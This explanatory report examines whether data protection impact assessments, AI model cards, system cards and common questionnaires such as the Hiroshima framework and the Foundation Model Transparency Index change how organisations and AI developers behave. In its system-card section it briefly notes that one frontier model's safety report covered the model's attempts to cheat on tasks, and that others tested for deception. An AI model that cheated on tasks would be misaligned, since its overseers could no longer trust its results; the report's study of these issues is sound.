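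Respondents to the consultation pointed out other gaps. DPIALab, a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, asked for a glossary, more practical criteria for judging severity, likelihood and acceptable risk, and more involvement of the people affected. It also wanted the EDPB to encourage organisations to publish the results. CEDPO (2026), a confederation of data protection associations, supported a common structure but argued that a template's value depends less on the form than on the quality of the analysis behind it.

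The template was still a draft in early December 2026. After the consultation closed, the law firm Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB Publish Template DPIA* reported that the EDPB was reviewing the responses. The template could eventually become compulsory under a pending EU proposal described in Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template*. The EDPB would write a common template and method, which the European Commission would review and adopt in a binding act. For AI, by contrast, the EU recently switched to a voluntary template for post-sale monitoring plans.

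The European Commission is also extending the DPIA model to AI. Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. The Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced a consultation on a questionnaire for these organisations. Some professionals whom Wairimu and colleagues interviewed would build these assessments on top of DPIAs, though there was also concern about "assessment fatigue".

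### What researchers have found

Nobody has measured how often a DPIA changes a project. The broadest survey of the research is *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild*, by Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues (2024). They searched four databases in November 2023, screened 746 records and followed up references to find 45 studies of DPIAs and the older privacy impact assessments (PIAs). Thirty of the studies reported primary research. Of these, 28 used qualitative methods such as interviews and case studies, and four used surveys, including two that used both. None was a controlled experiment.

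The quality of this work is uneven. Most of the qualitative studies did not describe how the researchers analysed their data, and most of the surveys used convenience samples. The one survey with a representative sample went to the data protection authorities of the 27 EU member states in 2013. Seventeen replied, but they gave opinions about privacy impact assessments and did not measure results.

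Iwaya and colleagues found positive points about privacy impact assessments (PIAs) in 43 studies and negative points in 39, so most studies contained both. PIAs made project teams justify the data they collected and gave developers a systematic way to turn legal principles into engineering controls. But practitioners described assessments that staff completed and then "put on a shelf", or started when changes were already limited and expensive. Some clients resisted the recommendations and wanted the final report to obscure the main problems so that critics couldn't use it. The findings conflict on whether PIA methods work at all.

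Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who studied PIAs in US government agencies, offer one explanation for the empty assessments. According to Iwaya and colleagues, they linked ceremonial PIAs to outside mandates, which an organisation may follow to appear legitimate while changing its practices as little as possible. This is close to the symbolic compliance that Edelman found in employment law. Bamberger and Mulligan saw value in internal or external oversight and in placing privacy experts inside operational units, where they can influence decisions from below, and did not conclude that mandates are useless. However, Wairimu and colleagues list the evidence for their 2012 study as interviews with four people connected to the Department of Homeland Security (one chief privacy officer and three former employees), which is enough to suggest which factors matter but not to show how much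 they matter.

The effect of DPIAs under the GDPR is hard to isolate because the regulation began to apply across the EU on a single day and brought large fines and data protection officers with it. If companies handled data more carefully in 2019 than in 2017, the DPIA may have had little to do with it. A researcher could compare projects that meet one of the nine criteria with similar projects that meet two, since the second group usually needs a DPIA. This comparison could still be biased, because companies decide for themselves how many criteria their projects meet.

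#### How professionals say they do it

The interviews by Wairimu and colleagues are the best recent evidence on everyday practice. They took place between February and April 2025 and lasted about an hour each. The researchers recruited the 26 participants through their own contacts and referrals from them, and 19 worked in Europe, counting Russia and Turkey. People who agree to be interviewed about privacy assessments probably take them more seriously than most, so the sample may make practice look better than it is.

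Many organisations use a short screening form to decide whether a project needs a data protection impact assessment. A US consultant warned that if the form only asks whether a project uses personal data, staff can avoid the full assessment by answering "no", even when it does. Questions about specific kinds of data, such as names or biometric records, are harder to evade.

Of the 24 participants who described how thorough the assessments were, half used or had seen a lightweight approach, and some of those who had seen one said it came close to box-ticking. Twelve of the 26 participants had no explicit criteria for a good DPIA. Nine judged it by whether it was complete, for instance whether it answered all the questions, but a box-ticking exercise would also meet that criterion. Nine judged it by whether it identified risks and ways to reduce them. A researcher in Belgium noted that a good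 template can ensure that people enter all the required information, but not that the information is correct.

Follow-up was patchy too. Of the participants who discussed checking whether organisations had put the agreed safeguards in place, six followed up themselves, while four could see little or nothing of what happened or weren't involved. Six participants said that organisations do not review DPIAs after completing them, although Article 35 requires a review when the risk changes. Only three discussed consulting the regulator, which suggests that consultations play a small part in most of these professionals' work, though it doesn't prove that they are rare.

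The interviews also show how practice can drift from a shared legal definition. The GDPR defines the relevant risk as risk to the people whose data an organisation uses. Participants mostly knew this, and several contrasted DPIAs with older PIAs that focused on the organisation. But the benefits of DPIAs they described were mostly to the organisation. Eleven mentioned compliance and governance, and eight said DPIAs help managers see what is happening inside their company. Eleven said they rarely or never involved the people affected. Iwaya and colleagues found the same problem in earlier studies, where organisations assessed risks to themselves instead of risks to their customers.

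Managers can see more of how their organisation uses data, which is probably the best-supported effect of data protection impact assessments. An organisation that has to map its data may discover uses that senior managers didn't know about. Whether it then stops any of them depends on what it does with the map.

### Assessments that led to something, and some that did not

The most promising case in the interviews comes from a senior privacy adviser in the Netherlands who had carried out about 50 assessments. The adviser writes "umbrella DPIAs", which identify common privacy risks in cloud services and propose ways to reduce them, and uses them to negotiate with the providers. The adviser also described using institutions' bargaining power to win audit rights. Independent auditors could then write their own questions and check whether the provider had kept data only for the agreed period,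 prevented improper access to it, and put the agreed safeguards in place.

Someone outside the cloud company wrote the assessment, and the company had to respond because it wanted the customers' business. The visible change was in the terms of the deal, such as audit rights, which do not prove that the provider redesigned its product. Wairimu and colleagues anonymised the interviews, so outsiders can't check the account against the contracts. But a customer with audit rights can check whether a provider's promise is true, which few readers of a DPIA can do.

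An umbrella DPIA also reduces what an organisation stands to lose by being honest. The adviser explained that it allows negotiations to begin without naming as controller a specific organisation that the regulator could then fine. In the disclosure game from the previous section, honesty was the better choice only if the chance of discovery exceeded 20%. If the umbrella arrangement cuts the loss for being honest from 1 to 0.25 (again an illustrative number), honesty is the better choice once the chance exceeds 5%. A customer writing about someone else's product also has less reason to hide its faults.

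FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low in its impact assessment, but the regulator still fined the club under Article 35, Rijo reports. That is an encouraging contrast with the US judges who deferred to employers' unexamined policies. However, a fine is much weaker evidence that the assessments work than a changed product would be. It shows that a regulator can reject an organisation's paperwork, and it may persuade other controllers to score their risks more carefully, or only to have a lawyer check the wording.

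Most assessments never reach a regulator or a powerful customer, and the result depends on who can say no inside the organisation. Four of the interviewees described different arrangements:

- A head of privacy in Poland blocks an activity if its risks are too high, and a UK privacy adviser would stop a project that turned out to be high-risk as a whole.
- A privacy manager in Brazil refers any high risk that staff cannot reduce in time to senior leaders, who must formally accept it.
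- A data governance manager, also in Brazil, works where projects can go ahead while staff are still adding safeguards. The organisation accepts the remaining risk for a while and documents the work.

The first arrangement gives a privacy specialist a veto. The second leaves the decision to people who presumably want the product to launch, but records their names with it. Under the third, the assessment changes what staff do after launch and may not delay anything. These accounts describe how each system is meant to work, and nobody counted how many projects the Polish or British specialists had stopped.

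By contrast, a consultant in Belgium reported that organisations do not share completed DPIAs internally, but set them aside and eventually forget them. The consultant advises clients to publish their DPIAs and revisit them every four or five months, but finds clients hard to persuade because they believe they have already finished.

### What made the difference

Expertise matters, but it was clearly not enough, because someone other than the expert usually has to fix the problems the expert finds. The Belgian consultant had about 20 years' experience and had worked on more than 100 assessments, twice as many as the Dutch adviser, but still saw clients forget them. A lack of expertise can also ruin a DPIA. A US privacy engineer pointed out that someone who doesn't understand a process can complete the screening form wrongly and conclude that there is little risk. A consultant in Lithuania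 said that in 99% of cases a single person handles data protection duties, and that this person is unlikely to know the law, the software and the business equally well.

Timing has a more direct effect. Five of the interviewees said that organisations mostly treat the assessment as an afterthought, and one added that this makes changes harder. Iwaya and colleagues report the same complaint from earlier studies, in which assessments were of little use once a team had fixed the design and spent most of the money. A privacy specialist might persuade engineers to drop a data field in a ten-minute conversation early on, but a month before launch the same request could mean rewriting the product and will probably need the backing of someone who can delay the release.

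The umbrella DPIAs suggest that a powerful reader can partly make up for a late assessment. The cloud providers had presumably designed their services long before the Dutch adviser assessed them, but they still agreed to audits because the customers could leave or at least threaten to. The regulator's power under Article 36 is formally stronger, since it can forbid the processing, but it applies only if the controller reports that a high risk remains. A customer can ask for changes regardless of how the provider scored itself.

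Requiring a signature is a weaker substitute. Iwaya and colleagues cite a study of 14 data protection officers in the Netherlands, in which requiring key people to sign the report improved their involvement and the report's quality. The EDPB's template likewise requires a responsible official to formally approve the report. But the official and the assessor usually work for the organisation that wants to go ahead. Outside consultants also depend on clients, who may not rehire them after an unwelcome report.

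None of this shows that DPIAs caused the changes. Organisations that give privacy staff a veto may care more about privacy, and would have dropped the same projects without a DPIA. The Dutch institutions might also have won their audit rights without one, just by asking. The DPIA plausibly added a written list of specific problems, which is easier to negotiate over than a general worry about the cloud.

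That help is also unevenly available. An Italian privacy lawyer told Wairimu and colleagues that large software vendors often supply ready-made DPIAs of their own tools because these save customers a lot of time. The US consultant who criticised the screening forms thought that vendors often make their assessments deliberately vague so that customers cannot hold them to account. A large group of institutions can reject a vague answer and ask again, but a small company that needs the software quickly will probably attach the vendor's document to its own DPIA and approve it.

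## Have model cards changed how AI models are documented and built?

The law requires data protection impact assessments, but most developers who publish a model card do so voluntarily. The main readers are people deciding whether to use the model, and no regulator has to approve the card. Cards have spread widely since 2018, but many contain little information. Researchers have rarely studied whether writing a card led a developer to change a model, and evidence that cards are common or informative doesn't show that it did.

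### The original proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with each model they release. Many people date the proposal to 2019, when the group presented it at a conference. At the time, models came with little or no information about where they worked badly, and people learned of failures only once the models were in use. The table shows how the group filled in the record's nine headings for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

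| Heading | What the developer records | Smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built it, when, and what type of model it is | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1 |
| Intended use | Suitable users and uses, and unsuitable ones | Finding smiling photos; not for judging emotions |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that may affect performance | Tested for age and gender; skin type, camera and lighting may also matter |
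| Metrics | How the developer measures performance, and why | Four error rates, including missed smiles and false alarms |
| Evaluation data | The test data and the reason for choosing it | Part of a public collection of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The same details, where the developer can share them | Another part of the same collection |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | Error rates for younger and older men and women |
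| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps to reduce them | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns | No results by race or skin type |

The quantitative analyses were the most demanding part, because an average can hide a large error rate for one group. Suppose a smile detector misreads 27 of 900 younger faces and 33 of 100 older ones. Its overall error rate is 6%, but its error rate for older people is 33%. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted results for combinations of groups. They cited a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of discrimination. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries, and the Black people were men who worked in its factories.

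To fill in the model card, the group had to break down the smile detector's results by age and gender. They found that it wrongly labelled older men as smiling far more often than other people, and suggested that further training on pictures of older men might help.

Mitchell and colleagues hoped users would compare models before choosing one, and developers would find biases earlier. Their second example was a model that scores online comments for toxicity. Its first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. The developers improved it without a model card, but Mitchell and colleagues argued that routinely writing cards might help such teams catch problems sooner.

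"Model Cards for Model Reporting" says that a card's accuracy depends on its author's integrity, and that cards are unlikely to be standardised enough soon to prevent misleading ones. It therefore recommends outside audits as well. Under its proposal, a card accompanies a model that has already passed a review of its benefits and risks. A card written only at that point can inform users but comes too late to affect the decision to release the model.

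### Hugging Face's label and template

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for anyone to download, did much to spread the format. Its website shows each model's README, the text file that describes the model, under the label "Model Card". The company does not check the file's content or structure when a developer publishes a model.

Hugging Face's *User Studies* describes how the company developed its model card template. Staff catalogued the sections that recurred in cards for about 100 of the most downloaded models, then surveyed eight people, including two machine learning engineers, a lawyer and an executive assistant. Respondents found the sections on uses and on limitations and risks the hardest to write. In response, Hugging Face provided default text about bias, risks and limitations, based on wording already common in popular cards. It also used its templates to generate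 cards for the 200 most downloaded models.

The company says the default text has increased the number of cards, but a developer who accepts that text can publish a limitations section without having looked for any limitations.

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, tested whether the "model card" label made a difference. They used 22 yes-or-no questions to compare 132 documents: 50 from popular Hugging Face models, 24 model cards from the code-sharing site GitHub, 28 from companies, and 30 GitHub descriptions that did not mention model cards. They concluded that the label was ineffective, because the Hugging Face documents covered about as much, on average, as the descriptions that did not mention model cards.

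Cards from companies and from developers who had chosen the format themselves covered more, though their writers may simply have cared more about documentation. Nvidia warned in its card for a person-detection model that the model might fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or in dark lighting, which could help someone buying security cameras. Few of the 132 documents were this detailed. Only 35% discussed bias or ethics, and fewer than 10% gave measurements to support the discussion.

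### What 32,111 cards contained

The largest survey, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), covers all 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (43%) had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. To see what the cards covered, the researchers used software to search headings and text for keywords, such as "CO2" for environmental impact. This method can identify a section but not check its accuracy.

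| Section | All cards | Cards for the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers probably filled in the training section most often because they already had the details. Limitations take more work to find and may put users off. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 contained text that model-building software had inserted automatically, so in most cases nobody had decided to write about emissions. The automatic text can still be useful, because it includes an emissions estimate that few developers would have worked out themselves.

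The cards also mostly lacked what the original proposal was meant to encourage, which was test results broken down by group. Developers who reported test results tended to give one score for the whole test set. Over time the training section became more common, while sections on limitations, evaluation and uses became less common. The number of models was doubling every 22 weeks, so an influx of newcomers may explain part of this decline.

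Later studies suggest that much of the text on risk in model cards is copied. According to *RiskRAG* (2025), Hugging Face had about 450,000 model cards in July 2024. About 64,000 had sections on risk, but only 2,672 of those sections, or about 4%, were unique. Some copying is reasonable because many models are adapted from the same few originals and inherit their flaws, but adapting a model can also introduce new flaws that the copied text cannot cover.

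Model cards written in original wording can still lack useful content. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) extracted 3,588 distinct mentions of risk from model cards and found that they largely described the same risks in different words, often bugs and errors in output. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) criticises cards that give general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", without reporting the tests or failures behind them. It also found that the use of safety keywords depended more on a model's developer than on its popularity. A developer's house style may therefore shape a card more than the number of people exposed to the model's faults.

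Model cards still vary even in their section headings. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face cards, including 97 for usage information alone. Dataset cards, a related format, also give little space to limitations. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found that 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards had all five recommended sections, but that the section on social impact, bias and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text in those popular cards.

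### An experiment with 42 models

Liang and colleagues also tested whether cards affect users. They chose 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded. These models dated from 2021 or 2022 and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team added them in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022. It then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before the change with those in the three weeks after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose sparse documentation it left unchanged.

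The comparison matters because downloads might have risen or fallen across the whole site. The method, known as difference-in-differences, subtracts that shared change:

effect = (change for models that received cards) − (change for comparison models)

The two batches gave very different results. In the batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. In the batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, slightly less than the 2.4% rise for the comparison models, so the estimated effect was about zero.

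Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and a general holiday lull should have affected the comparison models too. Chance seems at least as likely, given how few models were involved. The abstract of the journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), leaves out the experiment.

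At best, the result shows that some users are more likely to download a model with a detailed card, not that they read about its limitations or used it more carefully. A longer description might also increase downloads by making the model easier to find in a search.

The experiment is even less informative about developers. Someone else wrote the cards after the models were finished, and nobody recorded whether the developers then changed anything. If developers noticed the extra downloads, they might start writing longer cards. They would have a reason to build safer models only if users also preferred models with better results, and the experiment did not test that.

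### Checking 500 cards against their models

In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) went further than most researchers by running the models as well as reading their cards. They studied the 500 most downloaded Hugging Face models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. Four annotators checked each card for 39 items from the Hugging Face template and marked each as fully, partly or not available.

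Of the models, 81% lacked detailed information on the model itself, 80% on its training and 74% on its evaluation. About 96% had nothing on bias, risks and limitations. For 23% of the models, users could not tell which output meant "positive", because the labels were codes such as "Label0" and "Label1".

The abstract also states that about 88% of authors overstated their models' performance. To check this, the researchers compared the scores on the cards with scores from their own tests. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two things: how many of the texts that a model calls positive really are positive (precision, *P*), and how many of the positive texts it finds (recall, *R*):

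F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Researchers examined the model cards of 500 models. About 60% of the models had no reported score. Almost none of the cards gave details of the test data, so the researchers could not repeat the original tests. Instead they ran the models on three public datasets of tweets, Amazon reviews and financial news. About 88% of the models with usable scores, which made up fewer than half of the 500, did worse on these datasets than their cards reported.

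That is weak evidence of exaggeration. An accurate card might report 0.85 on hotel reviews for a model that scores 0.60 on tweets, because tweets are shorter and more sarcastic. Kadasi and colleagues cite a German-language model as an example of poor performance on the tweet dataset, which is in English. They also tested the models on 1,000 Reddit comments, mostly about politics. The models averaged 0.41, compared with the 0.74 reported on their cards, but the human annotators often disagreed with one another about these comments too.

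The study shows that users could not rely on a reported score to predict how a model would handle their own text. Cards that named the test data and unsuitable uses would have helped, but 99% of the cards had no information on unsuitable uses. Fuller cards correlated strongly with downloads (a rank correlation of 0.62) but only weakly with performance (at most 0.23). Kadasi and colleagues point out that good documentation might attract users, or that popularity might prompt developers to document their models better.

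### From model cards to system cards

Frontier developers have moved towards much longer documents. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and several competitors now release similar safety reports with new models. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), most system cards still concentrate on the model and omit controls such as user authentication, activity logs and limits on use, although the name suggests that they cover the whole product, including filters and other safeguards. The same study found that only a few developers update their cards with failures and fixes after release.

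The best of these reports contain far more than the 2018 headings called for. Mamirov and colleagues compared documents for five frontier models from 2025. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations, including attacks by several outside groups and tests of biological risk, cyber risk and deception. Anthropic's report on Claude 4.5 covered the model's attempts to cheat on tasks, studies of its internal workings and its welfare. Meta's report on Llama 4 had more about its environmental footprint and safeguards. Each report may be informative, but readers trying to compare the models would find that the reports cover different subjects and put them in different places.

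Mamirov and colleagues then used software to score the public documentation of 50 models. Developers such as xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The software combined votes from three language models on whether each topic had detailed, superficial or no coverage. The scores therefore measure how much a developer wrote about a topic, not whether the claims were true or the tests were good.

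Developers can also publish voluntary model cards late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Until then, people could use the model but could not read Google's account of its safety tests. That April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Each company used its own definition of when a report was due.

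Some developers publish no card at all. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), which concerns child sexual abuse material, checked the public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card. Of the systems with cards, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections dedicated to child safety. As the study notes, a company may have safeguards it does not document. But a parent or regulator cannot tell which companies have them.

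It is harder to tell whether disclosure is getting better or worse. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) compared successive releases in the same model families on 24 indicators from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores what developers disclose. Across 24 comparisons, disclosure about training fell more often than it rose. However, the researchers used the information available at the time of the study, so developers had had longer to add information about the older models.

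Information may also have moved from model cards to other documents. *ES-Trace* (2026) examined large changes in disclosure between releases of models that write computer code. It counted 14 declines and 7 improvements based on the model cards alone, but 7 declines and 16 improvements when it included documents linked from the cards. This reversal is a good reason to distrust any study that reads only the cards. Users also have to find and read several documents to learn what used to be in one card.

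### Has writing a card changed a model?

The closest thing to a controlled test on developers is a small experiment by Bhat and colleagues. Their tool, DocML, shows the model card headings beside the code as a data scientist works and points out empty sections before export. They randomly gave it to 8 of 16 participants. All had learned about model cards beforehand, and each had about 40 minutes to choose a model, build another and update the documentation.

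Three of the eight people with the tool wrote about ethics, compared with none of the eight without it. This is encouraging, but the groups were tiny. Even if the same three people would have written about ethics without the tool, there was a 10% chance that all three would end up in the group that had it.

Two of the three noted that the model used race and ethnicity as inputs. A developer who notices this while building a model can still remove those inputs or test whether they cause unfair results. But Bhat and colleagues studied the documentation and did not examine whether it led anyone to build a different model.

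The evidence on whether system cards affect release decisions is mostly indirect. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company in 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI's sprint from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson was well placed to see whether the reports influenced launches, but his general complaint about pace does not show whether any particular report did.

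Newsradio 600 KOGO's AI-assisted article *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also delayed a model release over safety concerns. The article does not link the delay to a system card. Even if the delay was caused by a test that later appeared in a card, OpenAI might have run that test anyway under its own safety framework.

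## Do common questionnaires make AI companies comparable?

Two model cards can contain different information under the same heading, because each developer decides what belongs there. Questionnaires reduce this variation by asking every company the same questions, but how much they reduce it depends on the questions. Two AI questionnaires take nearly opposite approaches. In the Hiroshima AI Process, set up by the Group of Seven (G7) countries, companies describe their practices in their own words and nobody grades the answers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other US universities, checks each company against 100 fixed indicators and publishes a score.

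### Thirty-nine open questions

The G7 launched the Hiroshima process in May 2023 and adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI later that year. It then asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to find a way to monitor who was applying the code. Twenty organisations in ten countries tested a draft questionnaire in the summer of 2024, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024). The OECD launched the reporting framework in February 2025.

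The Hiroshima AI reporting framework has 39 questions in seven sections, which range from risk identification and security to the labelling of AI-generated content. Companies choose how much to write, and whether to describe one model, the whole company or both. The OECD publishes the reports in full. According to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff confirm that a company has answered every question and that its links work, but do not verify the substance. The OECD can remove a company from its list for giving inaccurate information, but would presumably depend on others to find the inaccuracy.

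### Why readers could not compare the first reports

By late November 2025, 24 organisations had filed reports. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues reviewed all of them in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), written for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They also interviewed some of the framework's designers and users, and collected 110 survey responses from researchers, companies, policymakers and public interest groups. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the answers may not be typical of people who work on AI. Even in this group, about half had only a general idea of the framework.

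The 24 organisations included OpenAI, Google, several Japanese telecoms companies and a South Korean preparatory school. Their reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on a single model. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, which use AI systems that others may have built. The other ten mixed the two roles or took another approach.

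Suppose a bank wants to know which of two suppliers tests its models more thoroughly. One supplier describes the tests it ran on a named model, and the other describes its company policy on testing. Both have answered honestly, but the bank can't tell whether the second supplier applied its policy to the model the bank wants to buy.

The wording of the questions made this worse. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer with a general statement. Companies reported having policies on privacy but gave little detail about, for example, how they obscure personal information in training data. Most did not clearly separate practices already in use from pilots and plans, and few gave figures such as error rates. About a third relied heavily on links to outside pages, which can change after the company files its report.

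A report's length was a poor guide to its content. In the list of submissions that Bogen and colleagues compiled, TELUS Digital's report was the second longest, at 43 pages, even though the company marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Anthropic's report was 10 pages long. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail than they could and refer readers to existing documents written for other purposes.

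Common headings also failed to produce a common vocabulary. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, proposed a glossary after finding that companies often used words such as "safety", "quality" and "transparency" in different senses. Participants in the 2024 pilot had already asked for explanations of key terms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*.

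### What companies gained internally

Companies were more positive about writing the reports than outsiders were about reading them. Ema and colleagues interviewed staff from 11 of the first 19 companies to report (seven Japanese and four American). Many said that preparing the answers made departments coordinate and built a shared understanding of who was accountable for what. The OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a short account of the same interviews, adds that many companies valued aligning their terminology and clarifying roles as much as the published report. Bogen and colleagues describe similar benefits, including clearer responsibilities, a chance to find gaps, and shared language.

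A company can plausibly learn about its own practices by answering a questionnaire. An employee who has to describe how the company handles AI incidents must find out who handles them, and may discover that the security and legal teams each thought the other did. Data protection impact assessments also seem to show managers what their own organisation is doing.

The evidence is still thin. The interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes, and most interviewees were assessing company reports they had drafted themselves. Some companies mainly rearranged information they had already published, while others had to collect new data internally. A company that only rearranged old material may have improved its coordination, but it probably learned little about its models.

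Bogen and colleagues asked companies that had filed a report the more important question of whether doing so had helped change internal policy. The companies could answer "yes", "maybe" or "no", but the review does not say how many chose each. A published count would have been more useful than general statements about internal value. The review also discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which had filed reports, donate to Brookings, and that one of its ten authors has since joined Amazon Web Services. It is critical enough of large developers that these ties probably did not soften it much.

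### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD (2026) launched a revised framework on 28 May 2026. It separates model developers, application developers and deployers so each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, published on 23 November, says this makes reported practices easier to compare. The main changes the OECD announced do not include a glossary.

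The first round under the new version produced 31 reports between June and September, compared with 25 in all of 2025. More than 50 organisations had pledged to report, so at least 20 had not done so by the end of September. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon were on the list of pledges in May. Mistral, a French developer that had helped design the original framework but did not report in 2025, was also on the list. Google and Anthropic, which had both reported in the framework's first round, were not.

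The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, gives some early results. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessments that go beyond the model to cover the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach, and one of those eight is a company with fewer than ten employees.

The drop from 20 to eight is more informative than either number alone. The count of 20 organisations with practices for agent risks reveals little about what those practices were. One organisation might run simulated attacks on its agents every week, while another might have discussed agents at a single meeting. Somebody presumably had to read the descriptions to arrive at the count of eight, which is a good reason to keep the free text. Neither count shows whether the practices work, or whether the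 companies introduced them because of the form.

### One hundred fixed indicators

For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers start by deciding what the public should know about a developer. They turn this into 100 indicators and award a point for each one that the developer satisfies. One indicator, for example, is whether the developer discloses how much computing power it used for the final training run. Two researchers score every indicator independently, and the company can then contest the result. The table summarises the three editions, as described in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

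| Edition | Companies | Source of information | Indicators | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports by the companies | The same 100 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports by seven companies; public documents for six | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 40.7 | 95 |

The 2024 edition provides the best evidence that fixed questions get companies to disclose information. The indicators were the same as in 2023, but the researchers asked each company to submit a report addressing all of them. Companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, and every company scored in both years disclosed something new. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new disclosures accounted for about half of their points.

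Some of these disclosures were easy to make. Several companies earned points by clarifying that they did not use human labour to create training data. Other disclosures, such as the amount of computing power and the hardware behind a flagship model, took more effort or revealed more. There is no comparison group to show what the companies would have published without the index, but the information appeared in documents they prepared for it, so coincidence is unlikely. Wan and colleagues also report that companies set up internal transparency processes to take part, but not that any company trained or released a model differently.

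### How much disclosure was lost in 2025?

The average fell by about 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but the researchers had changed both the set of companies and the test. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that companies had become far more secretive.

Four of the 13 companies in 2025 were new: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each. The published group averages put Alibaba and DeepSeek at roughly 30 each. Removing all four gives an approximate average for the nine companies that returned:

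(13 × 40.7 − 14 − 14 − 30 − 30) / 9 ≈ 49

The newcomers therefore account for about 8 of the 17 points. The other 9 come from some mix of harder indicators, the departure of companies that took part in 2024, and real changes in disclosure.

The indicators were harder to meet in 2025. In earlier editions, a developer could earn a point for clearly describing several capabilities, even ones as broad as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised in the later stages of training. To earn a point for a reproducible evaluation, it had to publish the code and prompts. A company that disclosed as much as before could easily have lost points.

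Six companies appear in all three editions, which removes the effect of newcomers but not of the new indicators. AI21 Labs went from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. The other five all lost points between 2024 and 2025:

| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 | Submitted a report in 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 | Yes |
| Anthropic | −5 | No |
| Google | −6 | Yes |
| OpenAI | −14 | Yes |
| Meta | −29 | Yes |

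Readers can infer very little from the three smallest changes. Scores rose by 9.7 points on average between the researchers' first assessment in 2025 and the final one, mostly because companies clarified or updated their disclosures. A company could therefore lose five points by responding less to the researchers. Anthropic did not submit a report, so its score also depends on what the researchers could find themselves.

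Meta's fall is harder to explain away. It submitted a report in both years and faced the same indicators as Amazon, yet lost 29 points where Amazon lost two. The new indicators may have suited Amazon better, but only a large advantage would explain that gap. Meta and OpenAI also went from the highest scores of the six companies in 2023 to the lowest in 2025. A test that became harder for everyone would lower all the scores, but it would not move the top two companies to the bottom.

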